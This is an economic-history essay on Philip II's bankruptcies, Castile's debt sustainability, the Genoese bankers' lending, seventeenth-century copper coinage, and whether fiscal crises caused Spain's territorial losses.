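The two estimates of the bankers' losses in 1575 differ mainly in how they value the 5 percent juros with which Philip covered 8 million ducats of the debt. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley count these at full value, arguing that interest rates had fallen and that the Crown had always had the right to pay off old juros and issue new ones at lower rates. But they also cite sales from the early 1570s in which a 5 percent juro with a face value of 20,000 maravedís, a small unit of account, went for 17,000. At that price the bankers would have lost 15 percent of the 8 million, or 1.2 million ducats, bringing their total loss to about 18 percent. Drelichman and Voth add that bankers without collateral lost about half of what Philip owed them, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary exchange. The limit of 11 percent is therefore probably too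 low, even if 38 percent is too high.

### Rebuilding the king's accounts

Philip never had a full set of accounts, so nobody at the time knew exactly how bad his finances were. Drelichman and Voth reconstructed them for 1566 to 1596, starting with all 416 asientos from those years in the royal archive at Simancas. Earlier historians had mostly added up the sums on the contracts' first pages. Drelichman and Voth read every clause and found that only about 80 percent of that money was new borrowing. The rest was transfers and currency exchange.

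Other parts of the accounts are less certain. The revenue figures come from earlier historians' research, and where a year was missing, Drelichman and Voth used the lower of the two nearest figures. The military spending figures come from studies of individual campaigns. For interest on the juros, they had only six dated figures between 1560 and 1598 and estimated the years in between by linear interpolation. They estimated payments on the asientos from the terms of each contract, assuming that Philip repaid each loan in equal instalments over its life. They entered zero for 1576 and 1577, when he was paying nothing.

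No records show Philip's total civilian spending, such as the cost of his court and officials. Drelichman and Voth estimate it as the amount needed to make the accounts match estimates of his total debt at the beginning and end of the period. It came to 18.7 million ducats over the period, compared with 146.2 million for the military. They spread it evenly over the years after allowing for inflation. If historians have missed the cost of a campaign, that money is counted as civilian spending, probably in the wrong years. The totals for the whole period are therefore more reliable than those for any one decade.

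The table gives the main results as yearly averages in millions of ducats. The last row follows from the rows above it.

| | 1566–1574 | 1575–1584 | 1585–1596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.17 | 7.88 | 9.60 |
| Military spending | 3.40 | 3.04 | 6.95 |
| Other spending, apart from debt | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Primary surplus | 1.24 | 4.25 | 1.99 |
| Payments on juros | 2.35 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| Payments on asientos | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
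| Overall balance | −1.89 | +0.78 | −2.71 |
| Outstanding debt | 30.35 | 37.37 | 54.07 |
| Debt service ÷ military spending | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.68 |

In all three periods, Castile's revenue exceeded its spending on the military and government. It ran deficits because it had to service earlier debt while paying for current wars. Over the whole period, the primary surplus averaged 31.5 percent of revenue, compared with 19.5 percent in eighteenth-century Britain, which historians often treat as a model of sound finance. Debt service took 51 percent of Castile's revenue and 43 percent of Britain's.

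The middle column may be slightly too favourable. Drelichman and Voth put sales-tax revenue at 1.1 million ducats in 1575 and 3.2 million in each of the next two years, but Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley doubt that the Crown ever collected so much. If it collected no more in those two years than in 1575, average revenue for the decade would be about 0.4 million ducats a year lower, but the primary surplus would still exceed 3.8 million.

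### Could Castile have carried the debt?

A ruler can carry a debt indefinitely if it does not keep growing faster than his income. Drelichman and Voth compare Philip's debt with his revenue, because estimates of Castile's GDP differ by more than 200 percent. If PS is the primary surplus as a share of revenue, r the interest rate and g the yearly growth of revenue, the largest sustainable debt, measured in years of revenue, is:

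D* = PS / (r − g)

Debt stays constant relative to revenue when the primary surplus equals the debt multiplied by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. Between 1565 and 1596 the surplus averaged 0.315 of revenue, interest 9.40 percent and growth 3.37 percent. The stable level of debt was therefore 0.315 / 0.0603, or about 5.2 years of revenue. Philip's actual debt averaged 5.5 years. The difference is well within the margin of error, and Drelichman and Voth conclude that his debts were sustainable.

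The result is much worse for the last twelve years, 1584 to 1596. The primary surplus averaged 20.1 percent of revenue, interest 8.80 percent and growth 3.44 percent. The sustainable debt was about 3.7 years of revenue, but the actual debt was 5.7. To close the gap, Philip would have had to eliminate about a third of his debt or raise his primary surplus to about 31 percent of revenue.

Drelichman and Voth consider the deterioration mild. They also calculate that a primary surplus of 22.7 percent, only slightly more than Philip achieved, would have kept the debt steady. But that figure seems to assume a debt of about 4.4 years' revenue, which is roughly what he owed at the start of the period and considerably less than he owed by the end.

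The first decade looks no better than the last, as Castile could sustain a debt of 3.6 years' revenue but owed 5.9. The favourable average depends on the years from 1574 to 1584, when the sustainable debt rose to 7.5 years' revenue and the actual debt fell to 4.8. Those years included a default, a doubling of the cities' payments, a surge in silver and a lull in the fighting. Castile's debts were sustainable if it could expect such a decade fairly often.

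The formula is also sensitive to growth. Part of the increase in revenue came from new and higher taxes, which could not rise indefinitely. If revenue had grown by one percentage point a year less, the sustainable debt for the whole period would have been 4.5 years of revenue instead of 5.2. Drelichman and Voth report that their conclusion holds with other growth rates, with GDP in place of revenue, and with the debt that Philip escaped by defaulting added back. These checks make the average more convincing, but they do not remove the weakness of the last decade.

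Drelichman and Voth attribute that weakness mainly to military defeat. The Armada cost about 10 million ducats, more than a year's revenue, and Philip then spent a similar amount rebuilding the fleet. They estimate that victory in the Low Countries would have let him end his reign owing 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. Nearly all the reduction in debt would have come from lower military spending, since their estimate includes only about half a million ducats a year in extra Dutch taxes.

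This is a reasonable defence of the bankers, who could not have known in 1587 that the Armada would fail, but a weaker one of Philip's finances. More than half of his military spending since 1566 had gone to the Army of Flanders, so the war in the Low Countries was a regular expense. If Philip could repay his debt only by winning such a long war, the debt was riskier than the average suggests.

### Short of cash, or putting pressure on the cities?

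Drelichman and Voth argue that Philip was illiquid rather than insolvent, meaning that he could not find the cash for a given year's payments but could eventually pay in full. His expenses jumped with each campaign, while most of his taxes brought in the same amount every year and the silver fleets were unpredictable. Silver revenue had dipped before he suspended payments in 1560, 1575 and 1596.

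By Drelichman and Voth's estimates, the average interest rate on Philip's debt fell from 10.2 percent in the first decade to 8.8 percent in the last. This is good evidence against the older, much harsher view that Castile could never pay, because lenders who believed that would have demanded higher rates. The historian I. A. A. Thompson, for example, saw an "unbridgeable gap" between Castile's income and its unavoidable expenses, and Fernand Braudel thought that only irrational bankers could have kept lending.

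In *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577* (2015), Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley also think that Castile could pay, but they argue that Philip stopped paying his bankers in 1575 to defeat his cities, not because he had run out of cash.

The dispute began in April 1573, when Philip asked the Cortes for higher taxes to pay off the whole public debt over thirty years. The cities accepted the general idea but bargained over the terms. In December he proposed a tax on flour with no exemptions, which they strongly resisted. In September 1574 he raised their yearly payment from 1.2 to 3.7 million ducats without their agreement. Cities and merchants resisted the tax farmers he sent to collect it. A year later he suspended payments to the bankers.

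The suspension hurt the cities because the Genoese had borrowed much of the money for the asientos from savers and merchants in Castile. When Philip stopped paying the Genoese, they stopped paying their Castilian creditors, and he gave them legal protection against the resulting claims. Banks failed and trade suffered. The great fairs at Medina del Campo, where merchants settled their debts, did not meet again until 1578. Late in 1577 the cities gave in and agreed to pay twice as much as before 1574.

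Two facts support this account. In the first eight months of 1575 the Genoese signed asientos for 4.8 million ducats, more than in any other eight-month period, so lenders were not generally refusing Philip credit. He had also settled terms with his bankers by March 1577 but did not sign the agreement until December, immediately after the cities had voted the money.

It is less clear that Philip planned the credit freeze to put pressure on the Cortes. Some of the loans of early 1575 relied on the tripled tax, so he might soon have run short anyway if the cities kept resisting. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley cannot explain why he demanded so much when a smaller increase would have paid for more juros. He may have stopped paying because he was desperate, then found that the suspension gave him useful leverage over the Cortes.

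Neither account explains 1596 very well. Philip did not use that suspension to obtain a tax increase, and the cities welcomed the suspension. The Cortes had granted a special tax, the millones, after the defeat of the Armada, but it expired in 1596 and the cities could not agree to renew it. Drelichman and Voth partly blame the silver fleets, which did not sail in 1594. But Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley's figures put silver revenue at 6.2 million ducats in 1595 and 3.5 million in 1596, compared with an average of about 1.2 million in the four years before, so a shortage of silver is a poor explanation. The cost of the wars and the limit on new juros probably mattered more.

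Drelichman and Voth (2015), in *Duplication without Constraints*, accused Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley of repeating earlier findings without credit. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2016), in *Respond to "Duplications" by Drelichman and Voth*, replied that the accusation misrepresented their argument. Yet both pairs describe a kingdom that could have paid more tax. Philip could not spend money that his cities refused to grant, so their refusal could stop his payments even if they could afford more tax.

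### Why the bankers kept lending

Philip borrowed mostly from the same bankers before and after the suspension of 1575. Drelichman and Voth found from the contracts that the Genoese provided 67 percent of the loans before the suspension and 64 percent afterwards. Bankers who had lent to Philip recently provided 91 percent of the money in the seven years before it and 89 percent in the seven years after. These figures contradict Braudel's view that each default ruined one group of bankers and that another group then took its place.

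Lending usually earned enough to make up for the losses. The median asiento returned about 14 percent a year before costs, and Genoese bankers paid about 5 percent on their deposits. This left 9 ducats a year on every 100 lent, less the cost of moving and exchanging money. Drelichman and Voth put the average loss in the 1577 settlement at 38 ducats per 100, or little more than four years of this margin. After the suspension of 1575, the next came in 1596. *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits* (Drelichman and Voth 2011) shows, with a fuller calculation, that lending to Philip was profitable even on the worst assumptions.

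Many contracts also specified what would happen if things went wrong. Of the 393 asientos that Drelichman and Voth checked for such clauses, 270 had at least one. If a silver fleet came late, for example, Philip might pay later or at a lower rate of interest. The bankers were in effect selling him insurance, and the high returns in good years were the premium. Drelichman and Voth think the defaults extended this arrangement to events that were too large or too hard to define in a contract, such as the outcome of a war. This view fits the mild terms of 1597 better than those of 1577, when some bankers lost half their money.

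No court could force Philip to pay his lenders. Drelichman and Voth argue that he paid because the main Genoese families acted together. They find that 27 of the 63 families that lent to him formed a network, which provided 72 percent of the money. These families made loans jointly, intermarried and held collateral for one another's contracts. A family that made a private deal with Philip during a suspension of payments risked losing money the others owed it or collateral they held.

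Bankers outside the Genoese network had their own reason to refuse to lend to Philip. He needed more money than any of them could supply, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese. He would then no longer need the outside lender and could default on that loan too. Philip had exempted the Fuggers, for example, from the suspension of 1575, and their agent in Spain wanted to lend him money for his troops. But in September 1576 Hans Fugger warned his brother that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family like the Genoese. The Fuggers moved money to Flanders for Philip but made him no new loan until 1580.

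The Genoese lenders stayed united under pressure. Royal officials offered the Spinola and Grimaldo families better terms on their old loans in return for new ones, but the talks failed. Philip could wait for more than two years, but he could not finance his wars indefinitely without the lenders who controlled most of his credit.

### Ferguson's Law in the Spanish accounts

Niall Ferguson's claim that a great power risks losing its rank when debt service exceeds defence spending fits these figures poorly. Debt service, which here includes repayments of asientos as well as interest, as Ferguson's definition requires, came to 92 percent of military spending in 1566–1574, 114 percent in 1575–1584 and 68 percent in 1585–1596. On average, it exceeded military spending only in theic decade when Philip's budget was in surplus, and the ratio was lowest in the period when his deficits were largest.

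The ratio moved the wrong way because war increased military spending faster than it increased debt service. Ferguson allows for this by separating peacetime finance from wartime, when military spending nearly always surges ahead of interest payments. This qualification is sensible for a country that fights occasionally, but Castile was at peace for only six months of Philip's 42-year reign, so the law applies to almost none of it if wartime is excluded.

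Ferguson's mechanism requires interest to squeeze the military budget. After 1575–1584, the decade above the limit, average military spending more than doubled, from 3.04 to 6.95 million ducats a year, while debt service also rose. Philip's debts did not prevent him from building the Armada or from fighting on in the Low Countries after it failed. This evidence counts against the mechanism even if, as Ferguson could reply, 1575–1584 was as close to peace as Castile came and the ratio gave an early warning of Spain's later troubles.

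### The sack of Antwerp

The suspension of 1575 seems to be the clearest case of Philip losing territory because his treasury was empty. After he stopped paying the Genoese, they stopped sending money to his army in Flanders. Luis de Requesens, the governor of the Low Countries, died in March 1576. Spanish soldiers mutinied over their pay, and in November they sacked Antwerp, a city that had stayed loyal to Philip. The loyal and rebel provinces agreed in the Pacification of Ghent to unite against the mutineers, and they drove Spanish troops out of large parts of the country. Philip's forces recaptured Antwerp in 1585 but never conquered all of Holland and Zeeland.

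The economist James Conklin argued in 1998 that the bankers caused this disaster by cutting off the army's money, and that the experience led Philip to settle with them. Drelichman and Voth tested this claim by adding up the money that reached Flanders. German and Spanish bankers transferred 2.1 million ducats in 1576 and 1577, and the Crown physically carried another 400,000 there, for a total of about 1.25 million a year, compared with 1.1 million a year in the four years before the suspension.

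Philip had also sent enough to pay the mutineers. In August 1576 he owed them 123,000 écus, a coin that bankers used for payments in Flanders. Between May and August he sent 400,000 écus and set aside 300,000 of that for the mutineers. But after Requesens died there was no governor to carry out Philip's orders, and Dutch nobles who wanted to reduce Spanish influence seized control of the Council of State. By this account, the soldiers went unpaid because Philip had lost control of his government in Brussels.

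This is strong evidence against Conklin's version, but the treasury may still be partly to blame. The average for the four earlier years includes 1572, when transfers were low. About 1.3 million ducats reached Flanders in 1576, roughly a sixth less than the average for 1574 and 1575. Soldiers could also be angry about months or years of arrears that no single delivery would settle. Spanish troops in Flanders mutinied 32 times during Philip's reign, so late pay was a problem whether or not he was in default. Most of those mutinies did not unite the provinces against him, and the collapse of authority in Brussels better explains why this one did.

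Disputes over taxes, combined with religious conflict, had set off the revolt in the late 1560s. The retreat that followed the sack of Antwerp gave Philip's treasury some relief. He spent 16.8 million ducats on the Army of Flanders between 1577 and 1586, and 40.6 million over the next ten years, as he tried to win the provinces back.

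## Did lack of money break up the Spanish empire after 1598?

Philip II's successors had worse finances than he did and lost more land. Between 1607 and 1662 Philip III and Philip IV suspended payments to their bankers five more times, and they issued large amounts of copper coins in Castile worth far less than their face value. Spain recognised the independence of the northern Netherlands in 1648 and of Portugal in 1668. Catalonia broke away in 1640, but Philip IV recovered most of it.

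A shortage of money helped cause the revolts of 1640, because it led the government to demand soldiers and taxes from kingdoms that had contributed much less than Castile. The suspensions and the copper coinage explain the losses less well, because Castile used the copper coins and stayed loyal, and most of the American empire remained Spanish until the nineteenth century.

### Five more suspensions

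Ferguson dates the later suspensions to 1607, 1627, 1647, 1652 and 1662. As under Philip II, each settlement turned the bankers' short-term loans into long-term juros, which added to the yearly interest bill. The stock of juros grew 3.4-fold between 1594 and 1687, while revenue stagnated. Philip II never suspended interest on the juros, but in 1634 Philip IV's government seized some of that interest.

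Spain's truce with the Dutch lasted from 1609 to 1621. By the time it ended, Spain was also fighting alongside the Austrian Habsburgs in the Thirty Years' War, and in 1635 France declared war on Spain. *The 1628 Castilian Crydown* (García de Paso, 2001) cites government estimates that war cost about 5 million silver ducats a year in the 1620s. This was less than Philip II had spent in his last decade, but he had also received more silver. The Crown's American silver averaged about 2.4 million ducats a year between 1591 and 1596, and only 1.35 million between 1621 and 1625.

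Recorded royal silver then fell much further. Earl Hamilton, who counted the treasure registered at Seville, put the Crown's share at about 11 million pesos in 1596–1600 and under 1 million in 1656–1660. The mines had not run out. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022) report in *American treasure and the decline of Spain* that 7,500 tons of silver reached Europe in the sixteenth century and 26,000 in the seventeenth.

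The Crown received less silver partly through its own fault. According to Drelichman (2013), in *European State Finance (1348 to 1700)*, kings repeatedly confiscated private silver at Seville, which made smuggling more attractive. From about 1650 the colonies also spent more of their revenue on their own defence.

### Copper coins for Castile

Vellón, Castile's small change, had always contained a little silver. On 31 December 1596, a month after his last default, Philip II ordered the mint at Segovia to make it from pure copper. Sargent and Velde (1997), in *The Evolution of Small Change*, think he mainly wanted to avoid wasting silver, since new machinery at Segovia made coins that were hard to counterfeit. García de Paso puts more weight on the profit from the coinage. Philip limited the new coinage to 100,000 ducats a year, about 1 percent of his revenue, and ordered the mint to withdraw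 an equal amount of old coin, which suggests he was not trying to finance a war with it.

Philip III was more ambitious. In 1602 he halved the weight of new copper coins, and in 1603 he had the older ones restamped at twice their value. Someone with two coins marked 2 took them to the mint, which stamped a 4 on each, kept one and returned the other. The owner left with the same face value as before, plus a small allowance for travel, and the Crown gained a coin for little more than the cost of stamping it. If k is the number by which the new stamp multiplies a coin's value, the Crown's share of the coins is:

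1 − 1/k

The Crown kept half the coins when it doubled their value, two-thirds when it tripled their value and three-quarters when it quadrupled their value. García de Paso's estimates of the money created by the restamping of 1603 range from 1.2 to 1.9 million ducats.

The Cortes, Castile's assembly of cities, tried to stop the practice. In 1608 it granted Philip III other revenue in return for a promise to mint no more copper for twenty years. It released him from the promise in 1617 to help pay for fighting in Italy. It withdrew its permission in 1619, but by 1620 the mints had struck two and a half times the amount it had approved. In 1621, after the truce with the Dutch ended, the new king, Philip IV, ordered another 4 million ducats of copper coins without asking the Cortes.

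### What the copper earned

The table gives García de Paso's figures, converted into millions of ducats. The silver premium is the number of copper maravedís needed to buy one silver maravedí, averaged over the year. The last column is in silver, after subtracting what the premium cost the treasury.

| Year | Copper coined | Silver premium | Net gain to the Crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1621 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
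| 1622 | 2.7 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 1623 | 3.5 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 1624 | 3.8 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 1625 | 4.5 | 1.42 | 1.4 |
| 1626 | 1.9 | 1.55 | −0.6 |
| 1627 | 0 | 1.59 | −1.2 |

In 1623 copper paid for more than two-fifths of the war. Prices hardly rose at first, because people hoarded their silver coins or sent them abroad as copper took their place. García de Paso estimates that Castilians wanted to hold about 20 million ducats of money in total, while Velde and Weber, whom he cites, estimate 10 to 17 million. Once the copper alone exceeded what people wanted to hold, adding more could only lower its value. The copper stock reached 24 million ducats by the end of 1624, and prices rose 31 percent between 1623 and 1627.

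By March 1626, each new copper coin earned the Crown very little. The mints made 280 maravedís from a marc of copper, about 230 grams. The metal cost 80 maravedís and the minting 28, which left a profit of 172. But the armies abroad needed silver, and each silver maravedí cost 1.68 copper ones, so the profit bought only 102 maravedís in silver.

The Crown also lost money on its taxes because it collected most of them in copper. It needed about 3.65 million silver ducats a year from Castile's taxpayers, which at a premium of 1.5 meant about 5.5 million in copper. Once García de Paso allows for this loss, the profit on a marc falls to 30 maravedís. The loss continued after the government stopped minting in May 1626, because the old coins were still in circulation.

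The finance council concluded that the copper had done more harm than good, and García de Paso largely agrees. Yet his monthly figures add up to a gain for the Crown of about 11.5 million silver ducats between 1617 and May 1626, and a loss of about 3 million over the next 26 months. That left the Crown about 8 million ducats ahead, equal to more than a year and a half of war spending. This calculation leaves out the damage to trade and the losses of people who held the coins.

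### Overnight cuts

In March 1627 the government invited people to exchange their copper coins for a fifth of the face value in coin and the rest in four-year bonds that paid 5 percent in silver. But it had suspended payments to its Genoese bankers only two months earlier, and few people trusted the offer.

On 7 August 1628 Philip IV halved the value of all copper coins. The silver premium had reached 1.84, so the cut should have eliminated it. The premium fell to 1.10 overnight but no further, and silver did not return to ordinary use. García de Paso argues that people expected another cut and did not want to be holding copper when it came. They had good reason to expect one, since Philip's chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, had wanted a cut of 75 percent and wrote privately that August that this one was only a first step. Sargent and Velde report a smaller fall in the premium,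 from 1.50 to 1.18, but also find that it did not disappear.

The decree also promised that the Crown would strike no more vellón for twenty years. The government technically kept this promise for some time, because it raised money by restamping old coins instead. García de Paso (2000), in *La estabilización monetaria en Castilla bajo Carlos II*, connects the main restampings to wars: with France in 1636, with France, Catalonia and Portugal in 1641, and to recover Catalonia in 1651. A sharp cut in the coins' face value usually followed within a few years. The table gives the four most important cuts.

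| Date | What the government did | Silver premium before | Silver premium after |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1628 | Halved the value of copper coins | 1.84 | 1.10 |
| September 1642 | Cut most coins by three-quarters or more | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| October 1664 | Halved a new copper-silver coin and banned the older copper | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| 1680 | Withdrew most copper coins from use as money | 3.75 | 1.50 |

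After the 1642 cut, a coin's face value was almost the same as the price of its copper, but within six months the government had quadrupled the value of the oldest coins. It reversed the 1651 restamping after seven months, and another in 1658 even sooner. The value of savings held in copper therefore depended on the next decree. Prices in New Castile fell by about a quarter between 1642 and 1643, and by 45 percent between 1680 and 1682. The last reform succeeded because copper ceased to be the main money. In 1686 the government also raised the value of silver coins by a quarter, and they began to circulate again.

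### Why the silver coins stayed sound

Motomura, in *The Best and Worst of Currencies*, compares the Crown's policy to price discrimination, in which a seller charges more to customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Spanish silver coins circulated internationally. If the mint had put less silver in them, bankers in Antwerp or Genoa would have demanded more coins for the same debt, and owners of silver could have taken it to another mint. But small change circulated locally, and people in Castile had to use whatever the Crown issued.

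A Roman emperor could pay most of his army in his own coins inside his own borders, but Philip IV had to pay for armies in Flanders, Germany and Italy. Debasing his silver coins would have saved him little there and could have frightened the people who moved his money. He tried something similar once, in December 1642, when he ordered the mints to make a quarter more coins from the same weight of silver, but he gave up after less than three months.

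### When Spain lost its territories

The table sets the main financial events beside Spain's gains and losses of territory.

| Date | Finance and coinage | War and territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1607–1609 | Suspension in November 1607 | Ceasefire with the Dutch in April 1607; truce in 1609 |
| 1621–1628 | Heavy copper minting; suspension in 1627; copper halved in 1628 | Dutch war resumes in 1621 |
| 1635–1642 | Restampings in 1636 and 1641; severe cut in 1642 | War with France from 1635; Catalonia and Portugal revolt in 1640 |
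| 1647–1648 | Suspension in October 1647 | Spain recognises Dutch independence in 1648 |
| 1652 | Suspension; restamping of 1651 reversed | Barcelona surrenders to Philip IV |
| 1659 | Restamping of 1658 reversed | Peace with France, which gains northern Catalonia |
| 1662–1668 | Suspension in 1662; coinage cut in 1664 | Portugal wins the war; Spain recognises its independence in 1668 |

The Dutch had governed themselves since the 1580s, so the treaty of 1648 recognised a loss from decades earlier. Spanish and Dutch negotiators had agreed on most of the terms by January 1647, so the crown's suspension of payments that October cannot have forced Philip IV to make peace. An exhausted treasury may still have contributed to both the suspension and the peace.

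The revolts of 1640 have a clearer fiscal cause. In 1626 Olivares proposed the Union of Arms, under which every kingdom would maintain a fixed number of soldiers so that Castile would no longer carry most of the cost. Catalonia's assembly refused. During the war with France, Olivares quartered an army there, and the Catalans rebelled. When he told Portuguese nobles to help suppress the revolt, a group of nobles proclaimed their own king.

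The financial squeeze caused revolts where the government tried to spread the burden to people who believed their laws protected them from it. Castile had the copper inflation and paid most of the taxes, yet it did not try to leave. Portugal and the Crown of Aragon, which included Catalonia, had their own money, so the copper coinage did not drive them away. The last suspension of payments before 1640 had been 13 years earlier.

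In 1652 the Crown recovered Barcelona even though it suspended payments and cut the value of its coins that same year. France, Spain's main rival and Catalonia's protector, was in a civil war and could send little help. France's weakness apparently mattered more than the state of Spain's treasury.

Lack of money better explains Philip's failure to reconquer Portugal. After making peace with France in 1659, he could concentrate on one war, but he suspended payments again in 1662 and lost the decisive battle in 1665. Portugal also had English troops and French support, so it is hard to say whether a richer king would have won.

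Spain's debt service grew mostly after its main losses, although Ferguson argues that this growth forced Spain to retreat. Interest on juros took over 40 percent of Castile's revenue in the late sixteenth century, 52 percent in 1667 and 87 percent in 1687. Revenue fell by 46 percent between 1679 and 1687, enough to account for the whole rise after 1667 without any increase in interest payments. A succession dispute caused Spain's next great loss. Charles II died without children in 1700, and after a long war Spain lost its remaining lands in Italy and the Low Countries in the peace treaties of 1713 and 1714.

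### Why the American empire lasted

The suspensions hurt bankers in Europe much more than garrisons in America. Colonial treasuries collected their own taxes, paid local costs and sent the surplus to Spain, so the soldiers protecting Havana did not depend on loans from Genoa. When defence became more expensive after about 1650, the treasuries could send less, and Madrid ran short of silver.

The colonies were also worth keeping even in bad years. Drelichman calls them the Crown's one reliable source of income, unlike the Low Countries, which cost it far more than they paid. Abad and Palma's *The Fruits of El Dorado* describes precious metals as the backbone of the colonial enterprise, although Spain spent much of the revenue on unsuccessful wars in Europe. Merchants also had reason to accept Spanish rule because they needed royal convoys to protect their silver from pirates.

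Spain's rivals took some islands, including Jamaica in 1655, but never the great mining regions. They may have had little need to seize the mines, since trade and smuggling brought them silver without the cost of conquest. Abad and Palma find that England and the Netherlands gained the most from American metals.

The mainland colonies broke away after Napoleon invaded Spain and removed its king in 1808, leaving no king in Madrid for them to obey. Money was one of their grievances. From 1804, for example, the Crown had called in Church loans in Mexico to support its debt at home, which angered many landowners. But the empire had already survived more than two centuries of defaults. As in Rome in 260, the capture of the ruler explains the timing of the breakup better than the state of the treasury does.

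### The curse of silver

In 1600 the Castilian writer Martín González de Cellorigo complained that Spain had neglected its own kingdoms while pursuing American gold and silver. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, argue that he was largely right. A resource curse is the tendency of some resource-rich countries to grow more slowly than others.

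Economists first explained the curse through trade. Silver raised Spanish prices, which made imports cheaper and Spanish exports more expensive abroad. Charotti and colleagues report that the port of Santander shipped 17,000 sacks of wool a year in the early 1570s and only 605 by 1622. But Drelichman and Voth point out that this effect should reverse once the silver runs out, so it cannot explain a decline that lasted for centuries.

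Drelichman and Voth's own explanation is political. Before the silver arrived, the Crown had to bargain with Castile's trading cities for much of its money. In their view, this could have led to a settlement like England's after 1688, when Parliament gained lasting control over public finance. Instead, from the 1540s the king had a growing income from American silver that needed no vote in the Cortes. By 1596 it made up a quarter of his revenue, and it also helped him borrow. He could begin wars that the cities might have refused to fund, and fight them for longer. He also had less reason to give the cities any say over spending, and this freedom from their control outlasted the silver income.

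In 1591 the Cortes made the king accept some control over how he spent the millones, a tax introduced after the Armada. Within a decade he had filled the supervising commission with his own people, so the control was only nominal.

Modern data give the argument some support. Drelichman and Voth cite a study of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, in which those that relied more on natural resource exports grew more slowly, except among countries with good institutions, such as reliable courts and low corruption. The resource curse therefore depends on how well a country can restrain its government before the money arrives.

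The timing is a problem, because Charles V had already bribed and bullied the Cortes and crushed a revolt of the Castilian cities by the early 1520s, some twenty years before the great silver discoveries. Drelichman and Voth can reply with the more modest claim that silver stopped the cities from regaining power. Even that needs qualifying, because Philip II still depended on the Cortes for much of his revenue.

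Charotti and colleagues say that Spain's assemblies largely stopped meeting around the middle of the seventeenth century because the Crown no longer had to negotiate over taxes. But by then the Crown's recorded silver income had collapsed, which should have made it more dependent on the assemblies. Copper coinage fits these years better, since Philip IV minted it without the Cortes's consent in 1621, when he needed money for the Dutch war. Silver may have started the assemblies' decline, but any large income that didn't require their consent could have continued it.

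To estimate the effect on the economy, Charotti and colleagues built a "synthetic Spain" from countries whose combined record matched Spain's before 1500. For income per head the formula was roughly:

synthetic Spain = 0.73 × England + 0.12 × Sweden + 0.09 × Italy + 0.06 × France

Each country's income is indexed to 100 in 1500. The gap between the real and synthetic Spain is the estimated effect of receiving the treasure first. At the extremes, Spaniards were close to 40 percent richer than their synthetic counterparts by 1600 and 40 percent poorer by 1750. The gap averaged 12 percent in Spain's favour between 1550 and 1600, and 17 percent against it between 1650 and 1750.

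England accounts for almost three-quarters of the comparison, and its economy grew unusually fast after the mid-seventeenth century, so some of Spain's apparent decline may reflect England's growth. Charotti and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out one country at a time. Their results for income per head held up, though they varied more, but the result for total output did not hold when England was left out.

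Campos (2023), in *Discussion*, raises three other objections. First, Spain acquired colonies, new crops and new trade after 1500, as well as silver. Second, the silver arrived gradually, but the method assumes a single starting date. Third, the silver also spread to the comparison countries, so none of them shows what would have happened without it. If the effect on those countries was a fifth of the effect on Spain, for example, the method would capture only four-fifths of the true figure. This spread would make the curse look too small, but the other changes after 1500 could make it look much too large.

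Other research supports parts of the argument. Kedrosky and Palma (2025) find in *The Cross of Gold* that Brazilian gold left Portugal's income per head 40 percent lower by 1800 than it would otherwise have been. This second case is useful, but it relies on the same kind of comparison as the Spanish study and shares an author with it. In *Subjective Wellbeing in Spain's Decline*, Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura date Spain's economic decline from the 1570s to 1650. On that dating, the decline began while royal silver income was still growing, and just as Castile's cities agreed to pay twice as much in sales tax. War taxes may have caused some of the damage that other historians attribute to silver.

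Even a strong resource curse would not show that silver caused Spain to lose its territories. Without silver, Philip II might have had to compromise with the Dutch in the 1570s, and his successors might have fought fewer wars and had less need to press Catalonia and Portugal for help. But Philip might also have lost the southern Netherlands, which his silver-funded armies won back in the 1580s and Spain held for more than a century afterward.

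## When does a shortage of money break an empire apart?

The treasuries of Spanish America collected their own taxes and paid their own garrisons for more than two centuries before the mainland colonies broke away, but provinces elsewhere left within a few years of gaining the same powers. Five cases help explain the difference. The western Roman Empire broke up into kingdoms, and the Abbasid caliphate, a Muslim empire ruled from Iraq, broke up into territories under separate dynasties. The Soviet Union split into fifteen states. The Ottoman Empire survived a severe currency debasement, a soldiers' revolt and a century of deficits, while Britain gave up most of its empire by agreement.

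A simple comparison shows how a shortage at the centre might affect a distant governor. Let X be the money a province sends to the capital each year, P the value of the protection and other help it gets in return, and E the expected cost of a punitive campaign, meaning the damage it would do multiplied by its likelihood. The governor gains by keeping the money if:

X > P + E

Suppose a province sends the capital 10, receives help worth 8 and expects a punishment of 5 if it leaves. It loses 2 by staying and would lose 5 by leaving, so it does better to stay. If the capital runs short of money, it may demand 14, provide help worth only 4 and have so few spare troops that the expected punishment falls to 2. The province would then lose 10 by staying and 2 by leaving, so it would do better to leave, provided that its governor can collect the taxes and pay enough soldiers to keep order.

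### Africa's taxes and the western Roman army

In 439 the Vandals, who had crossed from Spain ten years earlier, captured Carthage. North Africa had been one of the western emperor's best sources of revenue and had fed the city of Rome. NovoScriptorium's *The end of ‘Mare Nostrum’* (2021) adds that revenue from Gaul must also have fallen considerably, and that the government had to cut the young emperor Valentinian III's own income to help the treasury. In 444 the government openly admitted that it could not meet its necessary expenses. In a law of that year, it explained that taxpayers could not supply enough food and clothing for either the new recruits or the existing army, and it introduced a sales tax of one twenty-fourth, shared by buyer and seller.

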